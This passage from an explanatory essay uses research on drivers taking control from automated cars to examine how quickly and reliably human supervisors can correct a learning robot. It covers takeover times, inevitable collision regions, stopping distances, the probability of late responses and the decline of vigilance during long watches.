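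To explain this, Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on braking, between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver with ten seconds to spare has no reason to grab the wheel in the first second. It makes more sense to check the mirrors, adjust the seat, and work out what is going on. EE World describes an experiment in which 26 people driving on a simulated motorway at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond to non-emergency takeover requests. The longest of these times don't measure how quickly those drivers could have responded.

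The lack of an age effect fits this explanation. Older people have slower simple reactions, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in takeover time in six studies that compared age groups, including one whose groups averaged 20 and 70 years old. If most of the interval is discretionary, a few tenths of a second of biological slowing can easily go undetected, particularly if older drivers are more cautious and start sooner.

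Part of the effect may also be an artefact, because short budgets cut off the slow responses that long budgets let researchers record. With a budget of 3 seconds, no experiment can record a takeover time of 4 seconds, because the car has already crashed and the driver is left out of the average. Zhang and colleagues mention this ceiling as a limitation but don't estimate how much of the budget effect it explains. It can't explain much in experiments where hardly anyone crashed.

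In robot supervision, a slow takeover is therefore weak evidence of a slow supervisor, who may be waiting on purpose, as experienced users did in the tunnel study. But supervisors will hurry only after recognising that the situation is urgent. A takeover request conveys some of that urgency, while a learner that is confidently making a mistake conveys none.

### Fast takeovers that go wrong

Short takeover times can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers under time pressure or mental load responded fast but dangerously, braking or steering violently. In *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three quarters of the drivers accelerated and steered after taking over, instead of braking, which timing the first pedal movement would not reveal. A third of those drivers remembered having braked.

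This is why researchers recommend budgets so much longer than the takeover times they measure. Liang and colleagues compared the two in ten experiments and found that the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended budget averaged 6 seconds more. They call the difference the takeover buffer, which drivers use to understand the situation and bring the car under control. The exact size of the buffer is not very informative, since researchers can only recommend budgets they tested, and some were aiming for comfort as well as safety. But none of the researchers thought a budget equal to the average takeover time would be enough.

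In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. They checked the clips by hand and kept 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or behind another car, to exclude takeovers made simply to turn or change lanes. The study doesn't measure reaction time, because these drivers usually received no takeover request from which to measure it. It does show that drivers often begin to take over before the system records the takeover. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer while the assistance was still on, typically less than a tenth of a second before it switched off.

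The danger often continued to grow after the takeover. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou warn against treating this delay as a reaction time.

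The finding sounds worse than it is, because even good braking can produce it. If s is the gap, c the closing speed, and b the amount by which the driver's car is braking harder than the car ahead, then

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

where TTC is the time to collision. It starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. Suppose that the gap is 30 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second, so that the time to collision is 3 seconds. Steady relative braking at 2 metres per second squared avoids the crash with 5 metres to spare. Yet c²/s is 3.3, so the time to collision keeps falling for almost three seconds, to about 2.2, before it recovers. Some of the 78.5% must be calm takeovers of this kind. Others clearly were not: in a separate set of safety-critical cases that Wang and Zhou reviewed, 40% of those with a rapidly closing gap fell below 2 seconds.

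A robot supervisor's task also continues after the first input. The arm still has to stop, and in the pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues it ran on for several centimetres. The correction has to be a good one too, which a short response time doesn't guarantee, because a supervisor can respond within half a second and still move the joystick the wrong way.

### Failures without a request

Under human gating the robot never issues a takeover request, so the most relevant driving experiments are those with silent failures, in which the automation makes an error and gives no warning. These experiments are much less common, and only 34 of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a request. The gap was still there when Safe-D (2021), an American road-safety research programme, ran a simulator experiment specifically to fill it.

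In studies from the meta-analysis that tested drivers both with and without a takeover request, drivers were 0.58 seconds slower on average without one. Across all studies, however, conditions without a request had the shorter mean takeover time, 2.40 seconds against 2.75. The most likely explanation is that experiments without a request are mostly Level 2 experiments, whose drivers are already watching the road. Level 2 conditions averaged 2.14 seconds, and conditions at Level 3 or above averaged 2.80. Watching the road may therefore make up for the lack of a request. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of experiment also differ in how urgent the situations were and what else the drivers were doing.

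Leaving out drivers who never react matters most when nothing prompts them to react. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested silent failures with 48 drivers in a simulator with Level 2 automation. In each of six scenes, the car didn't respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle or a parked car suddenly pulling out. The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 reported events, about 15%.

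These drivers had several advantages. Most were in their twenties and familiar with driver assistance, and they had been through a practice failure, so they knew what to expect. Three quarters also had a windscreen display showing what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both. Their success still depended heavily on what they could see. In the statistical model, the odds of a successful takeover at night were about a fifteenth of those by day, and the odds were about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. These ratios are very uncertain because each group had so few drivers.

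Wang and colleagues report an average lead time of 1.1 seconds, which is the time left before the collision, not the driver's reaction time. Subtracting it from the event length of around 10 seconds doesn't give the reaction time either, because each event began when the hazard, or some clue to it, first came into view. A parked vehicle at the side of the road may be such a clue, but the first visible sign of an error comes when somebody steps out from behind it and the car fails to slow down. The experiment didn't time responses from that moment. Stiber and colleagues had the same difficulty with robot errors that unfold slowly.

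Other evidence on silent failures is also discouraging. The survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention (2021)* describes a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. It concludes that watching the road is not enough to ensure a timely response. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving the car themselves. Supervising seems to slow people's responses even to hazards they would handle well when driving.

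### Test drivers on public roads

Professional test drivers of automated cars are probably the people in the driving literature who most resemble robot supervisors. Their employers train them and tell them to take over whenever they think it necessary, and they watch the road constantly. California required companies to report every time the automation disengaged, and the early reports had to include how long the driver took to resume control.

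In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed the first of these reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave usable times. After system failures, Google's drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average (165 cases) and Mercedes-Benz's in 0.84 seconds (487 cases). This is less than a third of the simulator average, and about as fast as people brake in an ordinary test car. However, timing began when the car alerted the driver to the failure, so the figures leave out noticing that something was wrong, which is the hardest part of a robot supervisor's job. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean, so a few responses must have been much slower.

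Both companies' drivers became slightly slower as the test fleets covered more miles. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust in the technology, which is plausible but weakly supported. The correlations are only 0.12 and 0.16, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation, and the cars and routes may well have changed over the same period.

Google also reported 69 times when the driver took over for safety reasons without an alert. These takeovers are much closer to human gating. Google replayed them in simulation and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. None of the 69 has a reaction time, because the reporting rule measured time from an alert.

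*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time (2019)*, which covers the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2017, notes that only the early versions required reaction times. This is probably why newer figures are scarce. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. The companies did their own timing, so it isn't clear that the gap between their averages reflects the drivers at all.

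### From drivers to robot supervisors

The model from the meta-analysis allows a rough estimate for someone in a robot supervisor's position. Take a Level 2 driver in an urgent situation, with no sound or vibration, no other task, nothing in the hands and no traffic to consider. Only the intercept and the urgency term remain:

$$T = e^{1.062 - 0.466} \approx 1.8 \text{ seconds}$$

With low urgency the result is 2.9 seconds. The model's error terms are large, so about two thirds of urgent experiments of this kind would have averages between roughly 1.2 and 2.8 seconds, and individual responses would vary much more. The urgent result of 1.8 seconds is about twice as long as the test drivers took after an alert. It is also twice the 0.9 seconds that the display, the reach of the hand and the software take together when the error is obvious and expected. The time needed to notice and judge the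 error could plausibly account for the difference.

Robot supervisors may take over faster than this. They know the learner is only partly trained, so they expect errors, and participants in the driving studies took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Supervisors also practise taking over far more than simulator volunteers do. Many keep a hand on the controls, whereas the drivers in the meta-analysis had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals.

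Other differences make the supervisor's job harder. Drivers share the car's point of view and can feel whether it is braking. A supervisor watching a robot through a camera gets a delayed and often flat picture, in which the robot's own arm may hide the gripper. The poor results at night and with hidden hazards suggest that a restricted view makes takeover much harder, although no one in those experiments watched through a camera. Drivers also have only a few possible corrections, mainly braking and steering left or right, while a robot arm can move in six or more independent directions.

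The biggest difference may be in how easy the error is to recognise. Drivers know from long experience how a car should approach the one in front. Wang and Zhou tested whether drivers of assisted cars use this knowledge. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before. When the assisted car was closing in faster than a human driver would have allowed, according to the model, the driver was more likely to take over in the next quarter of a second. Including this comparison improved the predictions only slightly, but the result fits the idea that people take over when the automation departs from what they would have done themselves. A supervisor usually has no such experience of a robot's task, so ambiguous errors will probably take longer to recognise than average takeover times in driving suggest.

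Continuous watching also has a limited effect on takeover time. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving (2025)*, drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to look up and to switch out of the automated mode. But awareness added little to the explanation of takeover time itself, which depends more on conscious decisions. If the same holds for robots, a supervisor who never looks away saves the time a distracted driver spends looking up but still needs most of the time the driver spends deciding.

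One to two seconds is a reasonable guess for how long an attentive supervisor with a clear view and a hand on the controls takes to respond to an obvious error. Subtle errors will take longer, and some will get no response. Researchers could measure response times fairly easily by making a robot commit known errors at known moments, then timing the corrections and counting the errors that nobody corrects.

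## How much time is available, and how often a takeover comes too late

Whether a response of one or two seconds is fast enough depends on the robot. The available time ends when an input can no longer prevent harm. For a collision, that moment comes before impact, because a moving robot takes time to stop or turn.

### States that already lead to a collision

If a vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away, no control input can prevent a collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, uses this example to introduce the inevitable collision region, the set of states from which a robot will eventually hit something whatever anyone does with the controls. When the robot is barely moving, the region is hardly larger than the obstacle. At higher speeds, it extends from the obstacle towards the approaching robot.

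*Inevitable collision states*, which introduced the concept, also applies it to places the robot can't see yet. Under its rule, a robot should never enter such a state, even if an unexpected obstacle appears. An obstacle hidden until the last second leaves a supervisor only that second to respond, however far away it was to begin with.

In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues tested their estimate of the permitted set against a map of free space, meaning road with no obstacle car on it. They note in a footnote that some free space lies inside the inevitable collision region. A patch of empty road just behind a parked car may therefore count as safe on the map, although a car that gets there at speed is certain to crash.

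The learner keeps control during the supervisor's response time T, so a supervisor who starts to respond at the edge of the inevitable collision region $\mathcal{R}$ is too late. Let $\mathcal{R}_T$ be the set of states from which the learner could enter $\mathcal{R}$ within T. The supervisor has to start responding before the robot enters $\mathcal{R}_T$. For human gating to be safe, the permitted set must therefore exclude all of $\mathcal{R}_T$, including many states in which nothing looks wrong.

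Supervisors have to judge this boundary by eye. LaValle writes that, except in simple cases, no practical method can accurately determine whether a state lies in the region.

### The stopping-distance condition

In the simplest case, a robot moves in a straight line at speed v towards a fixed hazard at distance D, and the supervisor can only brake. During the response time the robot covers a distance of vT. It then slows down at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). It stops in time if

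$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D$$

If D is the distance at the first visible sign of the error, solving for T gives the available time:

$$T_{\text{available}} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

The first term is the time until impact if nobody acts, and the second is the part of that time needed for braking. Road designers do the same calculation with distances. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) adds reaction distance and braking distance to work out how far ahead a driver needs to see.

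The table gives three illustrations, with assumed response times and braking rates.

| Illustration | Speed | T | a | Distance during response | Braking distance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car | 5 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 5 m | 2.1 m | about 7 m |
| Fast car | 25 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 25 m | 52 m | about 77 m |
| Robot arm | 0.25 m/s | 0.8 s | 2 m/s² | 20 cm | 1.6 cm | about 22 cm |

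A car travelling at 25 m/s is five times as fast as one at 5 m/s, but its braking distance is 25 times as long. In Kelly and colleagues' training runs, the obstacle cars stood about 30 metres apart, which leaves gaps of about 26 metres. At 5 m/s, a supervisor who saw an error at the start of such a gap would have nearly five seconds to start braking. At 25 m/s, the car could not stop within the gap even if the supervisor braked instantly.

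The arm covers nearly all of the distance during the response. Its speed of 25 centimetres per second is the limit in the standards that Helander and colleagues criticised. If the arm turns towards a glass 5 centimetres away at that speed, the available time is about 0.14 seconds, which is less than Fukaya's volunteers needed even when they had nothing else to do. To leave 0.8 seconds, the arm would have to move at about 6 centimetres per second.

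These figures assume that the learner keeps a steady speed during the response, but a learner that is making a mistake may also be speeding up. Researchers at Mobileye and Intel dealt with a similar problem for automated cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their safe following distance assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as possible throughout its response time. With a fixed hazard and a maximum acceleration of $a_L$, the condition becomes

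$$vT + \frac{1}{2}a_L T^2 + \frac{(v + a_L T)^2}{2a} \le D$$

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rule lets the car do anything during the response time, so the proof has to cover the worst case. Similarly, a supervisor who can't predict the learner's next action has to allow for the worst one. If the arm described in the table can accelerate at 0.5 m/s², it needs 47 centimetres instead of 22.

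The braking rate assumed for the cars may also be too high. Wang and Zhou identified 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. The drivers' hardest braking in the first three seconds after takeover had a median of 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of them exceeded 5 m/s². Many may not have needed to brake harder, but at 3.3 m/s² the fast car would need about 120 metres to stop.

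Steering can leave more time than braking, but only at higher speeds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the time to brake and the time to steer as the latest moments at which each manoeuvre still avoids a collision, and the time to react as the latest moment at which any available manoeuvre does. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second to move 2 metres sideways. In that second it travels 25 metres forward at 25 m/s, which is less than half its braking distance, but 5 metres at 5 m/s, which is more than twice its braking distance. The time to react applies only if the person picks the best manoeuvre, and choosing between two manoeuvres takes longer than just braking.

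At higher speeds, the supervisor also has to act on weaker evidence. With T at one second, they must start responding 1.4 seconds before impact in the slow car and 3.1 seconds before in the fast one. Drivers judge an approach partly by looming, which Wang and Zhou measure as the closing speed divided by the gap. When the supervisor must start responding, looming in the fast car is less than half as strong as in the slow car. Drivers probably compensate in part, since in Wang and Zhou's fitted model they brake harder at higher speeds for the same looming. Someone supervising an unfamiliar robot would have to learn to make the same adjustment.

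### How often a response is too slow

The proof Hasuo presents works because T is a maximum response time, such as 0.3 seconds. Human response times have no such maximum, so no value of T can guarantee that a supervisor will respond in time. It makes more sense to estimate how often the response will take longer than the time available.

A common choice for response times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It has no negative times and a long tail of slow ones. If m is the median and σ the spread of the logarithm, the probability that a response takes longer than t is

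$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Assume a median of 1 second and a log-spread of 0.5. About 8% of responses then take longer than 2 seconds, and about 0.3% (more exactly 0.28%) take longer than 4 seconds.

A 0.3% risk sounds small, but supervisors take over many times. If p is the probability that one takeover is late, the probability of at least one late takeover in n independent ones is

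$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Over 100 takeovers with 4 seconds available for each, the chance that at least one comes too late is about 24%. With 2 seconds, at least one late takeover is practically certain. Reducing the chance to 1% would require about 6.4 seconds per takeover, more than six times the median response time.

These assumptions are close to what researchers have measured in ordinary driving. In *Human Factors*, Koppa fitted lognormal distributions to combined braking times from 16 studies. For surprised drivers, the median was 1.18 seconds and the log-spread was 0.44, which puts 1% of responses above 3.31 seconds and about 0.3% above 4 seconds. A log-spread of 0.5 implies a mean 13% above the median, close to the 12% that Zhang and colleagues found for takeovers. But these figures come from people in cars, and nobody seems to have measured the slowest responses of robot supervisors. The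 result is very sensitive to how slow those responses are. With the same median but a log-spread of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the 24% becomes 65%.

People who never respond matter even more. In one experiment Koppa describes, a barrel rolled out of a pickup parked at the roadside as each of 12 drivers passed, and one of them made no attempt to stop or avoid it. If a person supervising a robot has a 1% chance of missing each error entirely, the chance of at least one late or missed takeover in 100 errors rises from 24% to 72%.

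Road designers allow for slow responses by planning for a reaction time well above the average. Koppa notes that the American standard for sight distance assumes 2.5 seconds, about the 95th percentile for surprised drivers. Robot teams could do the same, but a high percentile is much harder to measure than an average. The Mobileye and Intel paper proves that if an event has a small probability p, 1/p independent trials will include no such event at least 13% of the time. If 0.28% of takeovers are late, 1/p is about 360, and the chance that 360 takeovers include no late ones is about 37%. Seeing no late takeovers in several hundred is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare enough.

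### Anticipation and clustered lapses

A supervisor who expects an error, such as the learner cutting the next corner, can respond faster than these figures because most of the preparation happens before the error is visible. In Koppa's figures, drivers who knew that a signal to brake was coming had a median response time of 0.53 seconds. Only one response in a hundred took longer than 0.82 seconds, so nearly all of these drivers' responses were faster than the typical response of a surprised driver. The difference was smaller when a single research team tested both conditions, and surprise made responses 1.35 to 1.8 times as long.

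If the supervisor takes over before the error, even the arm with 5 centimetres of clearance can be safe at full speed. However, some of these takeovers will be unnecessary. Anticipation also works only for errors the supervisor can predict, and retraining may remove the familiar errors and leave the unfamiliar ones.

Anticipation also makes it unclear when the response starts. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that reaction times from controlled experiments fit real traffic badly, because responses depend on the situation and it is often unclear what counts as the stimulus. Within a single event, starting the clock half a second later shortens the response time and the available time by the same amount, so it doesn't change whether the takeover is in time. But the starting point matters a great deal when the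 two times come from different studies, as they do in all the illustrations here.

The 24% also assumes that takeovers are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who is tired or looking at a phone may respond slowly to several errors in a row. This clustering can make a session with no late takeovers more likely. If late takeovers were just as common overall but always came in groups of three, the chance of having any in 100 takeovers would fall from 24% to about 9%, but a session that had any would have at least three.

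Clustering also makes averages misleading. Suppose a supervisor's median response is 1 second in nine sessions out of ten, but 1.5 seconds in the tenth because they are tired. The share of late responses, those over 4 seconds, rises from 0.3% to 2.5% in the tired session, where the chance of at least one late takeover in 100 is 92%. Over the long run, about half of all late takeovers would happen in the tired sessions, and a team that timed this supervisor only when rested would miss them.

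### Harms with an earlier cause, and stalls

The hazards discussed so far are ones the supervisor can avoid just before they happen. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call such harms "locally avoidable" in *Trial without Error*. They had a person watch a program learn Atari games and block its disastrous moves. They deliberately chose locally avoidable disasters, so the person only had to recognise that one was imminent and needed no skill at the game. The game still had to run slowly enough for a person to step in, and Saunders and colleagues point out that this requirement rules out real-world tasks that are fast by nature.

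Other harms are caused much earlier. In the table-tennis game Pong, players who are about to lose a point often can't save it, because they made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. A robot might glue a part in the wrong way round, and by the time the lid doesn't fit, the glue has set. Reacting faster to the lid would not help, because the supervisor has to know the task well enough to spot the mistake while the glue is still wet. Saunders and colleagues note that driving has both kinds of disaster, and they expect human intervention to work better for the locally avoidable kind.

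A robot can enter the inevitable collision region well before it crashes. LaValle describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If the plane can't get out, the region includes every state inside the cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in. A supervisor who notices the problem only once the plane is inside is too late to prevent the crash, even if it is still a minute away.

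Stalls are at the other extreme. LaValle also considers a car that can't reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. The car is trapped, but it isn't in the inevitable collision region because it can stop and stay there without hitting anything. In the formula for available time, D/v grows without limit as the speed approaches zero, which is why waiting was safe in the tunnel study.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't wait like this, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) therefore treats a state as escapable only if the aircraft can fly a collision-free path from it that never ends, such as a circle. An aircraft in a narrow valley may have no such path, even if the nearest rock is far away.

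The mix of errors therefore affects the risk as much as the supervisor's speed does. If 90 of the 100 takeovers in the earlier calculation were for stalls and only 10 had a 4-second limit, the chance of at least one late takeover would be just under 3% instead of 24%. An average response time over all 100 would mostly reflect how long the supervisor leaves a stalled robot waiting, so researchers who report takeover times should separate stalls from errors that were heading for a collision.

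## Attention during long supervision

A supervisor who never notices an error does more harm than one who reacts slowly, and people tend to notice less the longer they watch. Psychologists began to study this during the Second World War, when radar operators on British patrol aircraft increasingly overlooked signs of German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

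### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simple imitation of the radar screen. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Accounts differ on whether it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes or in half an hour, which works out to only one skip for every 100 or 150 steps.

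Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies Press. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. These figures are averages over many people, and individuals rarely follow them closely.

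Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Participants who rested for half an hour after the first half hour recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when a phone message after an hour urged them to try harder. The call may have worked mainly because it interrupted the watch. Mackworth told a third group to expect more skips when a display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but they did no better than anyone else. Warning a supervisor that the next part of the task is dangerous may therefore achieve little by itself.

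People also respond more slowly to the signals they do detect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants pressed a button at occasional flashes of light while also watching a clock like Mackworth's. As the session went on, they missed more clock signals and took longer to respond to the flashes. Both effects were much smaller in a group that was interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes.

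### What changes as the watch goes on

A person can miss more signals for several reasons, and signal detection theory separates two of them. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone can tell signals from everything else. If H is the share of signals the person reports, F the share of non-signals they report by mistake, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

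$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The criterion is how much evidence a person requires before responding. When sensitivity drops, the person detects fewer signals, gives more false alarms, or both, whereas a stricter criterion reduces both detections and false alarms.

Through the 1960s and 1970s, most studies found that people became stricter about reporting a signal and that their sensitivity often didn't change. But Klein and Feltmate report that a meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) found a drop in sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The average effect size, which is the drop from the first to the last part of the watch divided by a measure of the random variation in the scores, was 0.71. When people compared a series of sights or sounds with a remembered standard, the average was 0.72 if the series was rapid (45 conditions) and 0.38 if it was slow.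 Someone supervising a robot also compares what they see with a remembered idea of how the robot should move, though it's hard to say what the event rate is when a robot moves continuously.

Some of this apparent loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. Suppose a person reports 90% of signals and 1% of non-signals, so d′ is 3.6. If they become stricter by half a standard deviation, they report 78% of signals and 0.2% of non-signals, and d′ is unchanged. But a test with only 100 non-signals can hardly distinguish 0.2% from 1%. A researcher who uses 1% both times will calculate that d′ has fallen to 3.1.

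Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate discuss, tested this explanation by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. One group also saw a few words for other creatures, which they sometimes reported by mistake. When the researchers compared only the responses to these words and to the targets, sensitivity no longer declined, but people still became stricter about which words they reported. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

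More recent work also considers lapses, when the person isn't attending at all. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note that one analysis found lower sensitivity, stricter criteria and more lapses, while later analyses using the same approach confirmed only the last two. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) agree with Thomson in their conference paper, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

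These explanations predict different kinds of late takeover. In the evidence accumulation model, a supervisor who raises the threshold by 20% needs an extra 0.02 seconds for an obvious error that used to take 0.1 seconds to judge, but an extra 0.4 seconds for a subtle one that used to take 2 seconds. Evidence that builds up more slowly has a similar effect. During a lapse no evidence builds up, so a dropped box can go unnoticed as easily as a slightly crooked grasp. If a supervisor's responses to obvious errors slow down late in a session, lapses are the more likely cause.

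### Exhaustion or boredom

Psychologists disagree about why attention fades. On the overload view, watching for a rare signal is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than the person can replace them. Grier et al. (2003) point out that people rate the mental workload of vigilance tasks they have done as high. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, and others in which lack of sleep worsened the decline.

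According to the underload view, attention declines because the task is monotonous and demands so little that people do it mindlessly or start thinking about something else. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and in which more engaging or varied tasks improved performance. People also report more off-task thoughts as the session continues.

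High workload ratings don't show that attention declines because people run out of mental capacity, since forcing yourself to pay attention to something boring can also be tiring. The effect of Mackworth's phone call is hard to explain by simple exhaustion, because a few words of encouragement can't restore capacity that has been used up. But people might keep some capacity in reserve. In one study, rewards during the watch helped only briefly, which is roughly what we would expect if that reserve were small.

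A compromise theory is that very low and very high demands both cause attention to decline. In one experiment, the decline was marked under low and high mental load and absent under intermediate load, though this result doesn't always replicate. In another theory, called resource control, the amount of mental resources stays constant, but people gradually lose control over where they direct them, and mind-wandering takes a growing share. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all of the results.

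The disagreement matters for robot training. A little extra work, such as labeling the stages of the task, could help supervisors who are bored but would make overloaded ones worse at supervising.

### Forty minutes in an automated car

The closest experiments to robot supervision are again about driving. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Participants found the task demanding and stressful, and had trouble staying engaged. Their detection of hazards fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018).

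When drivers detect 30% fewer hazards, the number they miss may rise by much more than 30%. If a driver detects 90% of hazards at the start, a 30% drop lowers detection to 63% and raises the share missed from 10% to 37%.

In a follow-up experiment, also led by Greenlee, drivers' ability to respond to hazards that the automation could not detect fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). DeLucia, quoted by Rice University (2019), took this as evidence that the difficulty of monitoring over time extends to automated cars. The two experiments support each other, but the second isn't an independent replication because they share a lead author and a method. Visual Expert, in a commentary on automated driving, calls it a "nearly universal finding" that supervisors respond more slowly the longer the automation has been driving.

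Nobody seems to have published a comparable curve for people supervising a robot that is learning. The driving results can't be assumed to apply to them, because Greenlee's participants only had to watch for hazards. A person supervising a robot also takes control regularly, which interrupts the watching, at least while the robot still makes many errors.

### When the learner's errors become rare

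People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they have only just started watching. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which a row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and participants looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. Targets made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. When targets were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms, so at least part of the effect came from a looser criterion for reporting a target. People also respond more slowly when targets are rare. In experiments described in the National Academies Press chapter, response times rose steadily with uncertainty about when a signal would appear.

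This effect is separate from the decline over time, which also occurs with fairly common targets. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched for pictures that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. The targets made up 10, 15 or 20% of the pictures, and detection still fell during the session.

In robot training, errors become rarer by design. As unsafe movements go from one in five to one in a hundred, Helander and colleagues' optimal criterion rises from 4 to 99 if the stakes are equal. With two bell curves of equal width, one for safe and one for unsafe movements, the share of unsafe movements that a supervisor using criterion β misses is

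$$M = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln\beta}{d'} - \frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

For a fairly sensitive supervisor, with a d′ of 3, this share rises from 15% to 51%, without any fatigue or carelessness.

The total number of missed errors still falls. In 100 movements, the early learner makes 20 errors, of which the supervisor misses 3. The later learner makes one error, which the supervisor misses about half the time. The learner's errors therefore fall by a factor of 20, but uncorrected errors fall only by a factor of six. If the supervisor treats a missed error as ten times as bad as a needless stop, the miss rate for the later learner drops to about 23%, but unnecessary takeovers become more frequent.

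Real supervisors must estimate the error rate from experience, and their estimate can lag. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, describes research in which the performance of people trained with frequent signals declined more than that of experienced operators once signals became rare. The decline was smaller when training used few signals. This is worrying for human gating, where the supervisor's first sessions are full of errors. But the National Academies Press chapter cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals were rare. The findings may be compatible, since a person's performance can decline more steeply and still be better on average.

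Gawron also describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis. A person who misses a few weak signals concludes that signals are rarer than they are, requires more evidence before reporting one, and then misses more. Robot supervisors are partly protected because a missed error often becomes obvious later, such as when a mug falls off the table. Feedback also reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. However, this kind of feedback comes too late to prevent the failure, and a supervisor may never get it from a robot that is always slightly off.

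### Reliable robots and less checking

Complacency is a separate problem. A supervisor who has seen the automation work well many times checks it less often. They may be rested and able to recognise an error but looking at something else when it happens. *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures* suggests that drivers of automated cars turn to phones and other distractions because of boredom, complacency or high trust in the system.

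The delay this causes depends on how long each look away lasts as well as on the total time spent looking away. Suppose that a supervisor looks away for a share f of the time, always for G seconds at once. If errors start at random moments, the probability that more than s seconds pass before the supervisor looks back is

$$P(\text{delay} > s) = f\left(1 - \frac{s}{G}\right)$$

for s smaller than G. Someone who looks away a third of the time, for 5 seconds at once, will start more than 2 seconds late on 20% of errors. If they look away just as much but never for more than 2 seconds, this never happens. Their normal response time comes on top of the delay in both cases.

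Toward the end of training, a supervisor may be tired of watching, expect few errors and trust the robot. To find out which of these is causing late takeovers, a team could introduce known robot errors at the same rate at the start and end of a session, repeat the session with fewer errors, and record where the supervisor is looking. If takeovers are late mainly because people are looking elsewhere, a clearer display won't help much.

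### The Tempe crash

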